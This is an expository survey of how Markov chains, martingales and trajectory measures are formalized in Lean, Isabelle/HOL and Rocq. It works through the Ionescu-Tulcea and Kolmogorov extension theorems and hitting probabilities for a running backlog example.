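# Stochastic processes, martingales and Markov chains in proof assistants

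## Proof assistants, probability and the kind of statement to be checked

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. The best known are Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). A stochastic process is a quantity that changes at random over time, such as the length of a queue or the price of a share. Much of the theory concerns two kinds of process, Markov chains and martingales. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Proofs that a queue will probably not overflow, or that a learning algorithm will probably not lose much, often use one or the other.

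Mechanical checking appeals to probabilists because probability texts leave a good deal unstated. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes translating an undergraduate probability textbook into Lean. One of the book's theorems about integrals was false as printed because a hypothesis it needs is stated elsewhere in the text. The AI agent doing the translation flagged the theorem and produced a counterexample.

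### What a proof checker guarantees

To prove something in Lean, the user writes the statement and then builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that split a goal into smaller goals or close it. The tactics assemble a complete formal proof. A small trusted program, the proof checker, accepts that proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Even if a tactic has bugs or a language model wrote the whole script, the checker normally rejects an invalid proof.

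According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means only that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean lets a user fill any gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and the editor still marks a theorem as finished when the gap is in an imported lemma it relies on. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap because Lean counts every `sorry` as an extra axiom, while a complete proof rests on at most three standard ones.

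The manual recommends a tool named comparator for proofs that may be deliberately deceptive, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A trusted person writes the statement in a clean file. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, definitions included, and passes the proof to several independently written checkers. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one of these checkers, which is itself a Lean program and can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

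After these checks, a false theorem could get through only because of a flaw in the logic, in comparator or its sandbox, or a bug that every checker shares. A correct proof of the wrong statement is much more likely. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign on natural numbers mean multiplication, and the second proves 1 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the proof, correctly, because 1 times 0 is 0, and displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. This error is easy to spot, but a theorem about a random process depends on many definitions, and a mistake such as a hypothesis that no process can satisfy may go unnoticed until a person reads the statement carefully.

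The theorem also concerns a model, and the model may be wrong. *What the Proofs Assume*, which lists the assumptions behind the formal verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, says that mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. If jobs arrive at a real queue more often than in the model, the queue can overflow even though the theorem about the model is still true.

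### Where a theorem can come from

Formal proofs of probability bounds build on existing libraries rather than starting from the axioms. Mathlib, the Lean community's library, passed two million lines on 28 October 2025 (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*), and by June 2026 the community's *Mathlib statistics* listed 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. Maintainers review each addition, partly to make sure that it works with the rest of the library.

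About fifteen people maintain the general-purpose material that comes with Isabelle, while the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) takes developments from anyone and referees them as a journal would. According to slides from EuroProofNet, a European network of proof-assistant researchers, Nipkow and Klein started the AFP in 2004. One of its purposes was to let Isabelle's developers see at once what a proposed change would break, so AFP entries get some of the upkeep that a main library would. The AFP's *Statistics* for August 2026 list 1,024 entries and about 325,400 lemmas.

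Rocq has several separate libraries. MathComp-Analysis provides general measure theory, and *Measure Construction by Extension in Dependent Type Theory with Application to Integration* (2022) documents part of it. Infotheo covers discrete probability and information theory, as *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

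A user is best off when the theorem they need is already in a main library. Mathlib contains the strong law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent repetitions tends to the mean. Its version assumes only that any two of the repetitions are independent, whereas textbooks usually assume that all of them are mutually independent. Shum derives the textbook version by proving that mutual independence implies pairwise independence and then applying the library theorem.

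Other theorems are in a downstream package, a public development that builds on a main library without being part of it. One example is the Lean construction of Brownian motion, the continuous random path that models a drifting particle. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) built it in their own repository and were still moving the code into Mathlib when they wrote *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*. The same proof checker approves downstream and Mathlib theorems, so both are equally proved. However, users of a downstream package have to keep versions matched, and parts of the package may be unfinished. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) builds on a version of the Brownian motion package that still contains `sorry` gaps, and uses an automatic audit to check that none of its reported results depend on them.

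The remaining possibility is that the theorem is only assumed. A formal statement can take any fact as a hypothesis, and the proof then shows only that the conclusion follows if the fact holds. This is common in probability. Coelho reports that 336 of the 450 graduate problems in StochBench, a 2026 Lean collection on stochastic processes, take the required properties as hypotheses because infrastructure such as the stochastic integral was missing. In Coelho's own library, 20 of the 804 catalogued results are marked as narrower than their names suggest. In eleven of those, the textbook conclusion is itself part of the assumed data, so the proof only extracts it from the hypotheses. Five of the eleven are standard theorems on Markov chains, including convergence to equilibrium.

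A hypothesis is harmless when it describes the system. For example, a theorem about a queue has to assume something like a probability of 0.3 that the queue grows at each step, because that defines the model. A hypothesis that stands in for a missing proof is a problem, because anyone who applies the theorem must prove the hypothesis or trust it. Such hypotheses are sometimes proved later. In the third version of the paper, Coelho only assumed a theorem of Lévy's that identifies Brownian motion by two of its properties, but had proved it by November 2026.

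### From Isabelle's measure theory to the packages of 2026

Joe Hurd's Cambridge thesis on verifying probabilistic algorithms dates from 2002, but the present libraries grew out of *Three Chapters of Measure Theory in Isabelle/HOL* (2011), by Hölzl and Heller in Munich. Earlier work in the same family of systems allowed only real numbers as measures, so no set could have infinite measure. Hölzl and Heller added infinity as a value, rebuilt the Lebesgue integral and proved the Radon–Nikodým theorem, which gives one measure a density with respect to another. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) applied the theory to two distributed protocols, and *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014) used it to prove convergence to the bell curve. Users of HOL4, a relative of Isabelle/HOL, also formalized laws of large numbers.

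Work on probability in Mathlib began later, again partly through Johannes Hölzl. In 2019 he added the measurable structure on the space of measures, which Mathlib's theory of random transitions (Markov kernels) now builds on. Ying and Degenne (2023), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, contributed about 9,200 lines on martingales and their prerequisites, one of the library's first pieces of probability theory. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, describes roughly 10,000 more lines on Markov kernels.

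In 2026 AI systems began to write much of the new material. Coelho used the coding assistant Claude Code throughout, and the finance library grew from about 52,000 lines at the time of the paper's third version to about 158,000 in November. Its companion paper, *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026), reports no known earlier machine-checked proof, in any proof assistant, of Itô's formula, the chain rule for functions of Brownian motion. Shum's project covers a textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems; the agent translates and people check the meaning. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* uses several agents to formalize large-sample statistics. It requires each assumption in a theorem to be justified by evidence in the source text or by a need of the Lean encoding, and reports any other assumption as drift.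 Because AI systems produce code so quickly, reading the statements takes up a larger share of the human effort.

### The backlog example and the vocabulary of probability

All the theory that follows uses one small example. A backlog, such as the number of jobs waiting for a machine, starts at 3. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.3 and falls by 1 with probability 0.7. It must not reach 10. The backlog cannot fall below 0, so the model also needs a rule at 0, and two rules are natural. In the *stopped* variant, the process ends when the backlog reaches 0, and the backlog stays there. In the *held* variant, a backlog of 0 stays at 0 for one step with probability 0.7 and rises to 1 with probability 0.3, so the process runs forever.

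The first two steps are enough to illustrate the basic terms. They have four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Level after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| rise, rise | 0.09 | 5 |
| rise, fall | 0.21 | 3 |
| fall, rise | 0.21 | 3 |
| fall, fall | 0.49 | 1 |

A **probability space** consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of sets of outcomes called events, and a measure that gives each event a probability and the set of all outcomes probability 1. The collection of events must be a **sigma-algebra**, which means that the complement of an event is an event, and so are the union and the intersection of countably many events. A process that rises or falls at each of two steps has four outcomes, and all 16 subsets of them can be taken as events. A smaller sigma-algebra describes what someone knows after seeing only the first step. It has four events: the impossible one, "the first step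 was a rise", "the first step was a fall", and the certain one.

A **random variable** is a measurable function of the outcome, meaning that for every measurable set of values, the outcomes that land in it form an event. The level after two steps is a random variable for the 16-event sigma-algebra. It is not one for the four-event sigma-algebra, because the level is 5 only for the outcome *rise, rise*, and an observer of the first step cannot always tell whether that outcome will occur. The **law** of a random variable is the distribution of its values. For the level after two steps, it gives 5 with probability 0.09, 3 with probability 0.42 and 1 with probability 0.49. On paper, the term "random variable" includes measurability, but in Lean, as Degenne and colleagues point out, measurability is a separate hypothesis, and having to supply it repeatedly makes proofs tedious.

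A property holds **almost surely** if the outcomes where it fails have probability 0. Suppose the model had a fifth outcome, a power cut, that has probability 0 and leaves the level at 2. The level after two steps would then be odd almost surely, though not in every outcome. *A formalization of the CHSH inequality and Tsirelson's upper-bound in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), a paper on quantum correlations, recalls Isabelle's definition, which amounts to the same thing and requires the exceptions to lie within a set of measure 0.

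A **Markov kernel** is a measurable rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over next states. In Degenne's weather example, the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day, and the kernel is this pair of distributions. Applying it twice gives the forecast two days ahead, so two days after a good day, the probability of a good day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The backlog's kernel sends every level *n* above 0 to *n* + 1 with probability 0.3 and to *n* − 1 with probability 0.7, and the two variants differ only at 0. Applying this kernel twice from level 3 gives the law above. Measurability holds automatically on a finite set of states with all subsets as events, but it must be checked when the state is, for instance, a real number.

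### Why unbounded time needs measure theory

When the number of steps is fixed, the probability of reaching 10 is a finite sum. The backlog can first reach 10 at step 7, by rising seven times in a row, which has probability 0.3⁷, or about 0.00022. Reaching 10 for the first time at step 9 takes eight rises and one fall, with the fall among the first seven steps, which has probability 7 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7, or about 0.00032. The probability of reaching 10 by step 9 is therefore about 0.00054. The two variants give the same probability up to step 12. From step 13, the backlog in the held variant can also reach 10 by falling to 0 and rising again.

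With no limit on the number of steps, an outcome is a whole infinite history, and we can no longer find the probability of every event by adding up the probabilities of its outcomes. In the held variant no single step has probability above 0.7, so the first *n* steps of any particular history have probability at most 0.7ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand by step 20 and tends to 0. Every individual history therefore has probability 0, although the set of all histories has probability 1. We also can't expect to give every set of histories a probability. Even on the real line, the Vitali set, the standard example of a non-measurable set, has no length consistent with the ordinary rules.

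Measure theory starts from events instead. "The level reaches 10 at some step" is the union of the events "it first reaches 10 at step 7", "at step 9" and so on. There are countably many of these events and no two can happen together, so the measure of their union is the sum of their measures. For this event, we could avoid infinite histories by defining the probability as the limit, as n grows, of the chance of reaching 10 within n steps. That definition does not extend to "the queue is empty infinitely often" or "the fraction of time it spends empty tends to some number", because neither can be determined from a finite part of the history. Assigning probabilities to these events requires a single measure on whole histories, called the trajectory measure.

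### The shape of a safety statement

A typical safety statement reads: from this start, the chance of ever entering the bad set is at most *p*. For the backlog, with *P* the trajectory measure from level 3 and *X n* the level at step *n*, the line in Lean is short:

`P {ω | ∃ n, 10 ≤ X n ω} ≤ p`

Here ω is an outcome, and the braces denote the set of outcomes in which the level is 10 or more at some step *n*. A measure in Mathlib takes values in the non-negative reals with infinity added, so *p* must be a number of that kind. Mathlib also gives a value to every set, measurable or not, as Ying and Degenne explain, so Lean accepts the line before anyone has proved that the set is an event. That proof is needed once the argument starts adding probabilities. A stochastic world model, which describes a whole system and its surroundings as a random process, would replace the queue's length with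 a far larger state but leave the form of the line unchanged.

Everything that the line refers to, and the proof behind it, has to exist as a formal object, and each object brings a question.

| Object | In the backlog example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory measure | one measure on all infinite sequences of levels from 3 | Does it exist, and who has constructed it formally? |
| Markov chain | the kernel of the stopped or the held variant | What follows from the kernel alone, and what if jobs arrive at random moments between steps? |
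| Filtration, the growing record of what is known | the levels up to step *n* | How does one state formally that a decision uses only the past? |
| Bound over all steps | a value of *p* | How can a calculation about one step control every step at once? |

The stopped system gets one excursion, while the held one starts afresh each time the queue empties, so the last question becomes whether any *p* below 1 can serve for both. An operator might also want to know how far the number of arrivals in a thousand steps can stray from 300, or what fraction of the time the held queue is empty. If the 0.3 is unknown and an algorithm has to learn from the arrivals which of several machines to use, the question is how much it loses while learning. If the level is a fluid that fluctuates continuously, there is no next step to calculate with. For any of these, once Lean has accepted a theorem, somebody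 still has to establish that the theorem's `X` moves the way the queue does.

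## Constructing the probability measure on infinite trajectories

The backlog's kernel *K* gives the probabilities for a single step, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of any finite history. For example, the levels 3, 4, 5, 4 have probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

A **cylinder** is a set of infinite histories that depends on only finitely many steps. For example, all the histories that begin 3, 4, 5, 4 form a cylinder, and its probability must be 0.063. Splitting this cylinder by the next step gives the same total, since the histories that begin 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 have probability 0.0189 and those that begin 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 have probability 0.0441. In this way the kernel fixes the probability of every cylinder.

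The event "the level reaches 10 at some step" is a countable union of cylinders but not itself a cylinder, because no fixed number of steps determines whether it occurs. We can add up the probabilities of those cylinders only if probabilities on the space of histories are countably additive, which can fail on a smaller space. Suppose we modelled the held variant using only the histories in which the backlog rises finitely often. Any finite history can continue without another rise, so every cylinder keeps its probability and finite additivity still holds. But there are only countably many such histories and each has probability 0, so a countably additive measure would give the whole space probability 0 instead of 1. No trajectory measure therefore exists on this space, although the one-step probabilities are unchanged. An existence proof must use some property of the full space of histories,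 and the two standard theorems do so in different ways.

### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

C. T. Ionescu Tulcea published the theorem in 1950. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives both the textbook proof and the changes that Lean required.

Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be measurable spaces. For each *n*, let κₙ be a Markov kernel from X₀ × … × Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁, which gives the distribution of the next state given the history up to time *n*. Then there is exactly one Markov kernel ξ from X₀ to X₁ × X₂ × … under which, for every *n*, the first *n* steps have the distribution obtained by applying κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁ in turn. For a starting state x₀, the measure ξ(x₀) is the trajectory measure.

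A Markov chain is the special case in which κₙ depends only on the last state. The general form also covers a machine that slows down with wear, so that its chance of finishing a job depends on how many it has already done, and a learning algorithm that chooses its next action based on all its past rewards.

The proof begins with finite histories. After two steps from x₀, the probability of a set *D* of pairs (x₁, x₂) is

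(κ₀ ⊗ κ₁)(x₀, D) = ∫ κ₁(x₀, x₁, D(x₁)) κ₀(x₀, dx₁),

where D(x₁) is the set of those x₂ for which (x₁, x₂) lies in *D*. For the backlog, the integral is a sum over the two possible first steps. Repeating the operation, which Mathlib calls the composition-product, gives a distribution on histories of any finite length.

Each cylinder then gets the probability of its defining condition under any of these finite distributions that covers enough steps to decide the condition, since further steps don't change this probability. This defines a finitely additive function on cylinders, called an additive content. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends a content to a measure on the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinders, provided the content is countably subadditive. Countable subadditivity follows from continuity at the empty set, which means that if A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … are cylinders whose intersection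 is empty, their probabilities tend to 0.

Proving continuity takes most of the work. Suppose for contradiction that every Aₙ has probability at least some ε > 0. We build a history that belongs to all of them, one state at a time. Let fₙ(x₁) be the probability of Aₙ once the first step has led to x₁, so that the probability of Aₙ is the average of fₙ under κ₀(x₀). As the sets shrink, the functions fₙ decrease to a limit *g*, whose average is also at least ε by the dominated convergence theorem. Therefore g(x₁) ≥ ε for some x₁, and every Aₙ still has probability at least ε from the prefix (x₀, x₁). Repeating the argument yields x₂, then x₃, and so on.

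The result is an infinite history such that, given any of its prefixes, every Aₙ still has probability at least ε. Each Aₙ depends on only finitely many steps, so once the prefix includes all of them, the probability of Aₙ is 0 or 1. Since it is at least ε, which is positive, it must be 1, and the history belongs to Aₙ. This holds for every *n*, so the sets have a history in common. In the earlier example, the same procedure produces a history with infinitely many rises, which the smaller space does not contain.

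Uniqueness is easier to prove. Cylinders generate the sigma-algebra and the intersection of two cylinders is a cylinder, so two probability measures that agree on all cylinders agree on every event. A similar argument shows that ξ(x₀) depends measurably on x₀, which makes ξ a kernel.

The proof needs no topology on the state spaces. It picks each state using the fact that, on any probability space, a function whose average is at least ε takes a value of at least ε somewhere. The proof can do this because the kernels are given, so every prefix already has a distribution for the next state. According to the lecture notes *Building Infinite Processes from Regular Conditional Probability Distributions*, assuming such kernels amounts to assuming that the relevant conditional probabilities are regular. This assumption replaces the topological assumptions of other extension theorems.

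### The Kolmogorov extension theorem

Some models are not defined by kernels. If time is continuous, there is no next moment, so it is natural to describe the model by the joint distribution of its states at each finite set of times. For Brownian motion, these joint distributions are normal.

Let *T* be any set of times. A **projective family** assigns to each finite subset *J* of *T* a distribution P_J for the states at the times in *J*. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that if *H* is a subset of *J*, ignoring the times outside *H* turns P_J into P_H. For instance, the backlog levels at steps 1 and 2 are (4, 5), (4, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 1) with probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49. Ignoring step 1 merges the two pairs that end in 3 and gives the distribution of the level after two steps, with probability 0.42 on level 3. A **projective limit** is a single measure on complete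 histories that has every P_J as its distribution at the times in *J*. Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that a unique projective limit exists under a condition on the state spaces.

The condition is needed for continuity at the empty set. A projective family defines an additive content on cylinders just as kernels do, but without kernels there is no way to extend a prefix one state at a time, so the proof uses compact sets instead. If every finite selection from a sequence of closed compact sets has a common point, then so does the whole sequence. A measure is **inner regular** with respect to compact sets if the measure of every event is the supremum of the measures of the compact sets inside it.

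Suppose again that the shrinking cylinders Aₙ all have probability at least ε. Inside each Aₙ, choose a cylinder Kₙ over a compact set so that the part left out has probability at most ε/2ⁿ⁺¹. The parts left out have total probability at most ε/2, so for every *n* the intersection K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ has positive probability and is therefore not empty. By compactness, some history lies in all the Kₙ, and so in all the Aₙ.

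Immler's *Projective Limit* carries out the last step explicitly in Isabelle. The proof takes one point from each finite intersection, uses a diagonal argument to select a subsequence that converges at every relevant time, and shows that the limit lies in all the sets. In Lean, Degenne and colleagues isolate the property used in this step. They call a collection of sets a compact system if every sequence of its sets with empty intersection has a finite part with empty intersection. They prove that cylinders over closed compact sets form such a system, and that a content that is inner regular with respect to a compact system is continuous at the empty set.

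Immler's 2012 version allows any index set but requires the same Polish space at every time. A Polish space, such as the real line, has a countable base of open sets and a complete metric that generates its topology. The Lean version allows a different state space at each time. Each space must be complete and have a countable base, but its metric may put distinct points at distance 0 or infinitely far apart. The family may also consist of finite measures instead of probability measures. Degenne and colleagues note that almost no textbook lets the state space vary with time. Allowing this did not change the proof, and Mathlib's compactness lemmas were already general enough for the weaker metric condition. The two versions give the same result for real-valued processes.

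When there are uncountably many times, every event in the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinders still depends on at most countably many of them. The set of continuous paths is therefore not an event, and constructing Brownian motion requires a further theorem to obtain continuous paths.

### Choosing between the theorems

*Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (Hölzl, 2017) formalizes the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, although Immler's theorem was already available. Immler's theorem requires Polish state spaces, which would have limited how far users could combine processes into larger ones, since they would have to check the condition for each new state space.

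| | Ionescu-Tulcea | Kolmogorov |
|---|---|---|
| Times | 0, 1, 2, … | any set |
| Data | a kernel from each finite history to the next state | a consistent joint distribution for each finite set of times |
| State spaces | any measurable spaces | spaces whose finite measures are inner regular, such as Polish spaces |
| Step that finds a common history | choose one state at a time | compactness |
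| In Isabelle | Hölzl | Immler |
| In Lean | Mathlib | the package `kolmogorov_extension4` |

The Ionescu-Tulcea and Kolmogorov theorems both apply to the backlog, because the natural numbers form a Polish space, and by uniqueness they give the same measure. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is more convenient because we know the kernel, and it needs no package beyond Mathlib. Lean users get the Kolmogorov theorem from a separate package. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a release of 5 November 2026 (*kolmogorov_extension4*, 2026).

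### What the formal versions had to change

On paper, the distribution of the first *n* steps is κ₀ ⊗ … ⊗ κₙ₋₁. Marion found that this product is a problem in Lean, because the triples ((x, y), z) and (x, (y, z)) have different types, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z). Mathematicians treat them as the same, but in Lean a kernel defined on one type does not accept elements of the other. Degenne notes that the composition-product is associative mathematically, but that in Lean the equation stating this does not type-check until the user inserts explicit conversions between the types. Likewise, a history of steps 1 to *a* paired with a history of steps *a* + 1 to *b* does not have the same type as a history of steps 1 to *b*.

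Marion's solution is to make every kernel return the complete history. `partialTraj κ a b` takes a history up to time *a* and gives a distribution on histories up to time *b*, in which the first part is a copy of the input. For the backlog with the history 3, 4 up to time 1, `partialTraj κ 1 3` gives:

| History up to time 3 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.09 |
| 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0.21 |
| 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.21 |
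| 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.49 |

The output of one such kernel now has the type that the next one takes as input, so ordinary composition applies. Marion proves that composing the kernel from *a* to *b* with the kernel from *b* to *c* gives the kernel from *a* to *c*. The definition is recursive, and each step keeps the history so far and appends a new state drawn from the next kernel. The definition still contains conversions between types, but users never see them. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the kernel truncates the history, so the expression is meaningful for all *a* and *b*.

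The continuity proof raised a related difficulty, because on paper it uses sections, the sets of continuations that extend a given prefix to a trajectory in Aₙ. In Lean, the indices of these continuations come with proofs that they are at least 1, then at least 2, and so on as the prefix grows. Marion avoids sections by adapting an idea that van Doorn and Macbeth used for iterated integrals. The Lean proof works with functions on complete histories, and integrating out the states from time *a* + 1 to *b* gives another function on complete histories.

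The final object, `traj κ a`, takes a history up to time *a* and returns a distribution on infinite histories. Marion also proves that, given everything up to time *b*, the conditional expectation of a quantity that depends on the whole trajectory is its average under `traj κ b`, started from the history so far. The proof uses an equality between two joint distributions, which is enough because the quantity being averaged is measurable. A more obvious proof would use the claim that a trajectory drawn from `traj κ b`, started from a history *x*, almost surely begins with *x*. This cannot be proved in general in Lean, because it requires showing that the histories different from *x* have measure 0, and a single point need not be a measurable set in an arbitrary measurable space. The problem does not arise for the backlog, where every set of levels is measurable.

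Hölzl did not face these problems because Isabelle has no dependent types. States at all times belong to one Isabelle type, although the set of allowed states and its sigma-algebra may vary with time. A finite history is a function that takes a dummy value at times outside the history. The theorem and its constructions take about 340 lines. Marion considered using this approach in Lean, which would have avoided the trouble with indices. But the resulting kernel would take a whole infinite trajectory as input and use only the beginning, whereas `traj` takes only the finite history.

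### Infinite products of measures

If each kernel κₙ ignores the history and always returns the same distribution μₙ₊₁, the states are independent and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives the product of countably many probability measures. It also gives products over arbitrary index sets, again without topological assumptions, whereas Kolmogorov's theorem covers such products only for suitable state spaces. The proof for arbitrary index sets uses a decreasing sequence of cylinders A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …. Each cylinder depends on finitely many coordinates, so the whole sequence depends on only countably many. If the other coordinates are fixed at arbitrary values, the Aₙ correspond to sets with the same probabilities in a countable product. A measure already exists on that product, so the probabilities tend to 0 if the intersection of the Aₙ is empty.

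Hölzl proves the same corollary in about 90 lines, replacing an earlier proof of about 300 lines that did not use the theorem. Marion notes that Shinnar and Trager had already constructed arbitrary products in Rocq in 2022 without using Ionescu-Tulcea. Mathlib's developers discussed such products from at least 2023, when Kudryashov suggested a common definition for finite and infinite products in *Measure on an infinite product*. One developer in that discussion needed them for a statistical physics model with a random variable at each grid point. Marion's code supplied them on 25 March 2025.

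The resulting measure is `infinitePi`, which Mathlib's *Infinite product of probability measures* characterizes as the only measure that gives every box the product of the probabilities of its sides, where a box restricts finitely many coordinates separately. This gives a second way to build the backlog, using infinitely many independent coin flips that each come up "rise" with probability 0.3 and "fall" with probability 0.7. For example, the flips *rise, rise, fall* have probability 0.063. The levels are computed from the flips step by step and have the same distribution as under the Ionescu-Tulcea construction. This version is useful for questions about the number of arrivals, because the arrivals, unlike the levels, are independent.

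### The backlog's trajectory measure

For the kernel version, Mathlib's *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem* provides `trajMeasure μ₀ κ`, the distribution of a trajectory that starts from a state drawn from μ₀ and then follows the kernels. For the backlog:

- the state space at every time is the natural numbers, with all subsets as events;
- μ₀ puts probability 1 on level 3;
- κₙ takes the history x₀, …, xₙ and returns K(xₙ).

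Lean requires a proof that each κₙ is a Markov kernel. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1. *K* is measurable because every subset of its domain is an event, and reading off the last entry of a history is also measurable.

An outcome ω is now an infinite sequence of levels, and the level at step *n*, written `X n ω` in the safety statement, is just its *n*th entry. The distribution of the first three steps is the one that `partialTraj` gives, so the histories that begin 3, 4, 5, 4 have measure 0.063, as they should. The unsafe event is

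{ω : ωₙ ≥ 10 for some n} = ⋃ₙ {ω : ωₙ ≥ 10}.

Each set on the right depends on a single step and is therefore a cylinder, so their countable union is an event. "The queue is empty infinitely often" is also an event, because it is the intersection, over all *N*, of the unions of the sets {ω : ωₙ = 0} with *n* ≥ *N*.

The sets ωₙ ≥ 10 overlap, so we add the probabilities of the disjoint cylinders "the level first reaches 10 at step *n*" instead. The terms for steps 7 and 9 total about 0.00054. Step 11 has 35 possible paths, each with nine rises and two falls, which contribute 35 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7², or about 0.00034, and bring the sum to about 0.00088. All the terms are non-negative, so every partial sum is a lower bound on the probability of reaching 10. Adding terms can therefore show that the upper bound *p* in the safety statement is too small, but cannot prove that it holds.

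## Modelling a system as a Markov chain in discrete or continuous time

Proving an upper bound on the chance that the backlog ever reaches 10 requires facts about the whole chain. The way the user writes down the chain affects how hard those facts are to prove.

### Matrix, function or kernel

The transition probabilities of a chain with finitely many states form a square matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a vector of state probabilities gives the distribution one step later, so the chain can be studied with linear algebra. *Stochastic Matrices and the Perron–Frobenius Theorem* (Thiemann 2025) defines Isabelle types for such matrices and vectors. In its matrices, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from *j* to *i*, so each column sums to 1. Many textbooks use the opposite convention, so users have to transpose matrices copied from them.

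Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, also chose matrices, partly because inverting one gives the expected reward of a fixed strategy. They had first tried to build on Hölzl's model, in which the valid states form a finite subset of a possibly larger type. Functions in Isabelle are total, so every function on states also needed values at the invalid ones, and every theorem needed an assumption that its states were valid. They avoided this by making the type finite. But a finite type fixes the states when the program is compiled, which did not suit Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), whose programs in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* read problems from files.

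The held backlog has no upper limit, so a finite matrix cannot represent it, but a function that assigns each state a discrete distribution over next states can. Markov kernels also allow states such as a real-valued temperature, but they require measurability proofs that discrete distributions never need.

### Hölzl's chains and their trace space

Hölzl, in *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL*, uses functions of this kind. The paper describes the Archive's Markov_Models entry, whose theory of chains and decision processes takes about 7,600 lines. Hölzl calls the approach coalgebraic, because a coalgebra is a map from each state to some structured collection of next states. Here the structure is a probability distribution. The type of discrete distributions already guarantees that the probabilities sum to 1, so the user has nothing to prove about the chain before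 using it. The backlog takes one line:

`K n = do { rise ← bernoulli_pmf (3/10); return_pmf (if rise then n + 1 else n - 1) }`

The line flips a coin that comes up true with probability 0.3 and moves the level up or down. In Isabelle, 0 − 1 is 0 for natural numbers, so the line defines the held variant. The stopped variant needs a separate case for level 0. Hölzl's example is the held chain with a rise probability of 1/3.

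From *K*, Hölzl constructs the trajectory measure for each starting state *s*, which the paper calls the trace space T s. Isabelle did not have the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem at the time, so the construction uses independent draws. Each step draws a next state for every state at once, for example "from 3 go to 4, from 4 go to 3, from 5 go to 4", and the chain follows the instruction for its current state. The sequence of independent draws has a product measure, and mapping the draws to the resulting path gives T s.

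Users can then forget the construction and work with the iteration rule. For a measurable non-negative function *f* of the path,

E_s[f(ω)] = Σ_t K(s)(t) · E_t[f(t·ω)],

where t·ω is the path ω with the state *t* put in front. To average over all paths from *s*, we average over the first step and then over the paths from there. Hölzl proves that T is the only family of probability measures that satisfies the rule.

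Textbooks usually define a Markov chain as a sequence of random variables that is memoryless and time-homogeneous, meaning that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Hölzl proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Hölzl's version of the textbook definition compares conditional probabilities only when both conditions have positive probability. Without this restriction, the backlog example would not count as a Markov chain. The probability of level 4 at step 1, given level 3 at step 0, is 0.3. Homogeneity would require the probability of level 4 at step 2, given level 3 at step 1, to be the same, but the level at step 1 is never 3, so this probability is 0/0, which Isabelle evaluates as 0. Hölzl points out that an earlier HOL4 formalization by Liu and colleagues omits the restriction, and so covers only chains in which every state has positive probability at every time.

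### Reaching a set of states

Let h(k) be the probability that the stopped backlog reaches 10 from level *k*. By the iteration rule, h(k) = 0.3 h(k + 1) + 0.7 h(k − 1) for levels 1 to 9, and h(10) = 1. At level 0 the process stays put, so the rule gives only h(0) = h(0), which is true of any number. The equations therefore have many solutions, including h = 1 everywhere. Hölzl proves that the probability of reaching a set is the least non-negative solution, for infinite chains as well as finite ones. Here the least solution has h(0) = 0, and

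h(k) = ((7/3)ᵏ − 1) / ((7/3)¹⁰ − 1).

From level 3 this is about 0.00245, so the safety statement for the stopped variant is true for *p* = 0.0025 and false for *p* = 0.0024.

In the held variant, the equation at level 0 is h(0) = 0.7 h(0) + 0.3 h(1), so h(0) = h(1). The equation at level 1 then gives h(2) = h(1), and continuing up the levels shows that every value equals h(10), which is 1. The held backlog therefore reaches 10 with probability 1, so no *p* below 1 works.

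This also follows from a general lemma of Hölzl's. If a chain can visit only finitely many states before it enters a set, and every state it can reach has a path into the set, then it almost surely enters the set. The held backlog can visit only levels 0 to 9 before it reaches 10, and from any of them ten rises in a row are enough to reach 10. The proof relies on fairness, which means that if a chain visits a state infinitely often, it almost surely takes each possible transition from that state infinitely often. A path that avoided the set forever would visit one of the finitely many states infinitely often, and so would eventually take the transitions that lead into the set.

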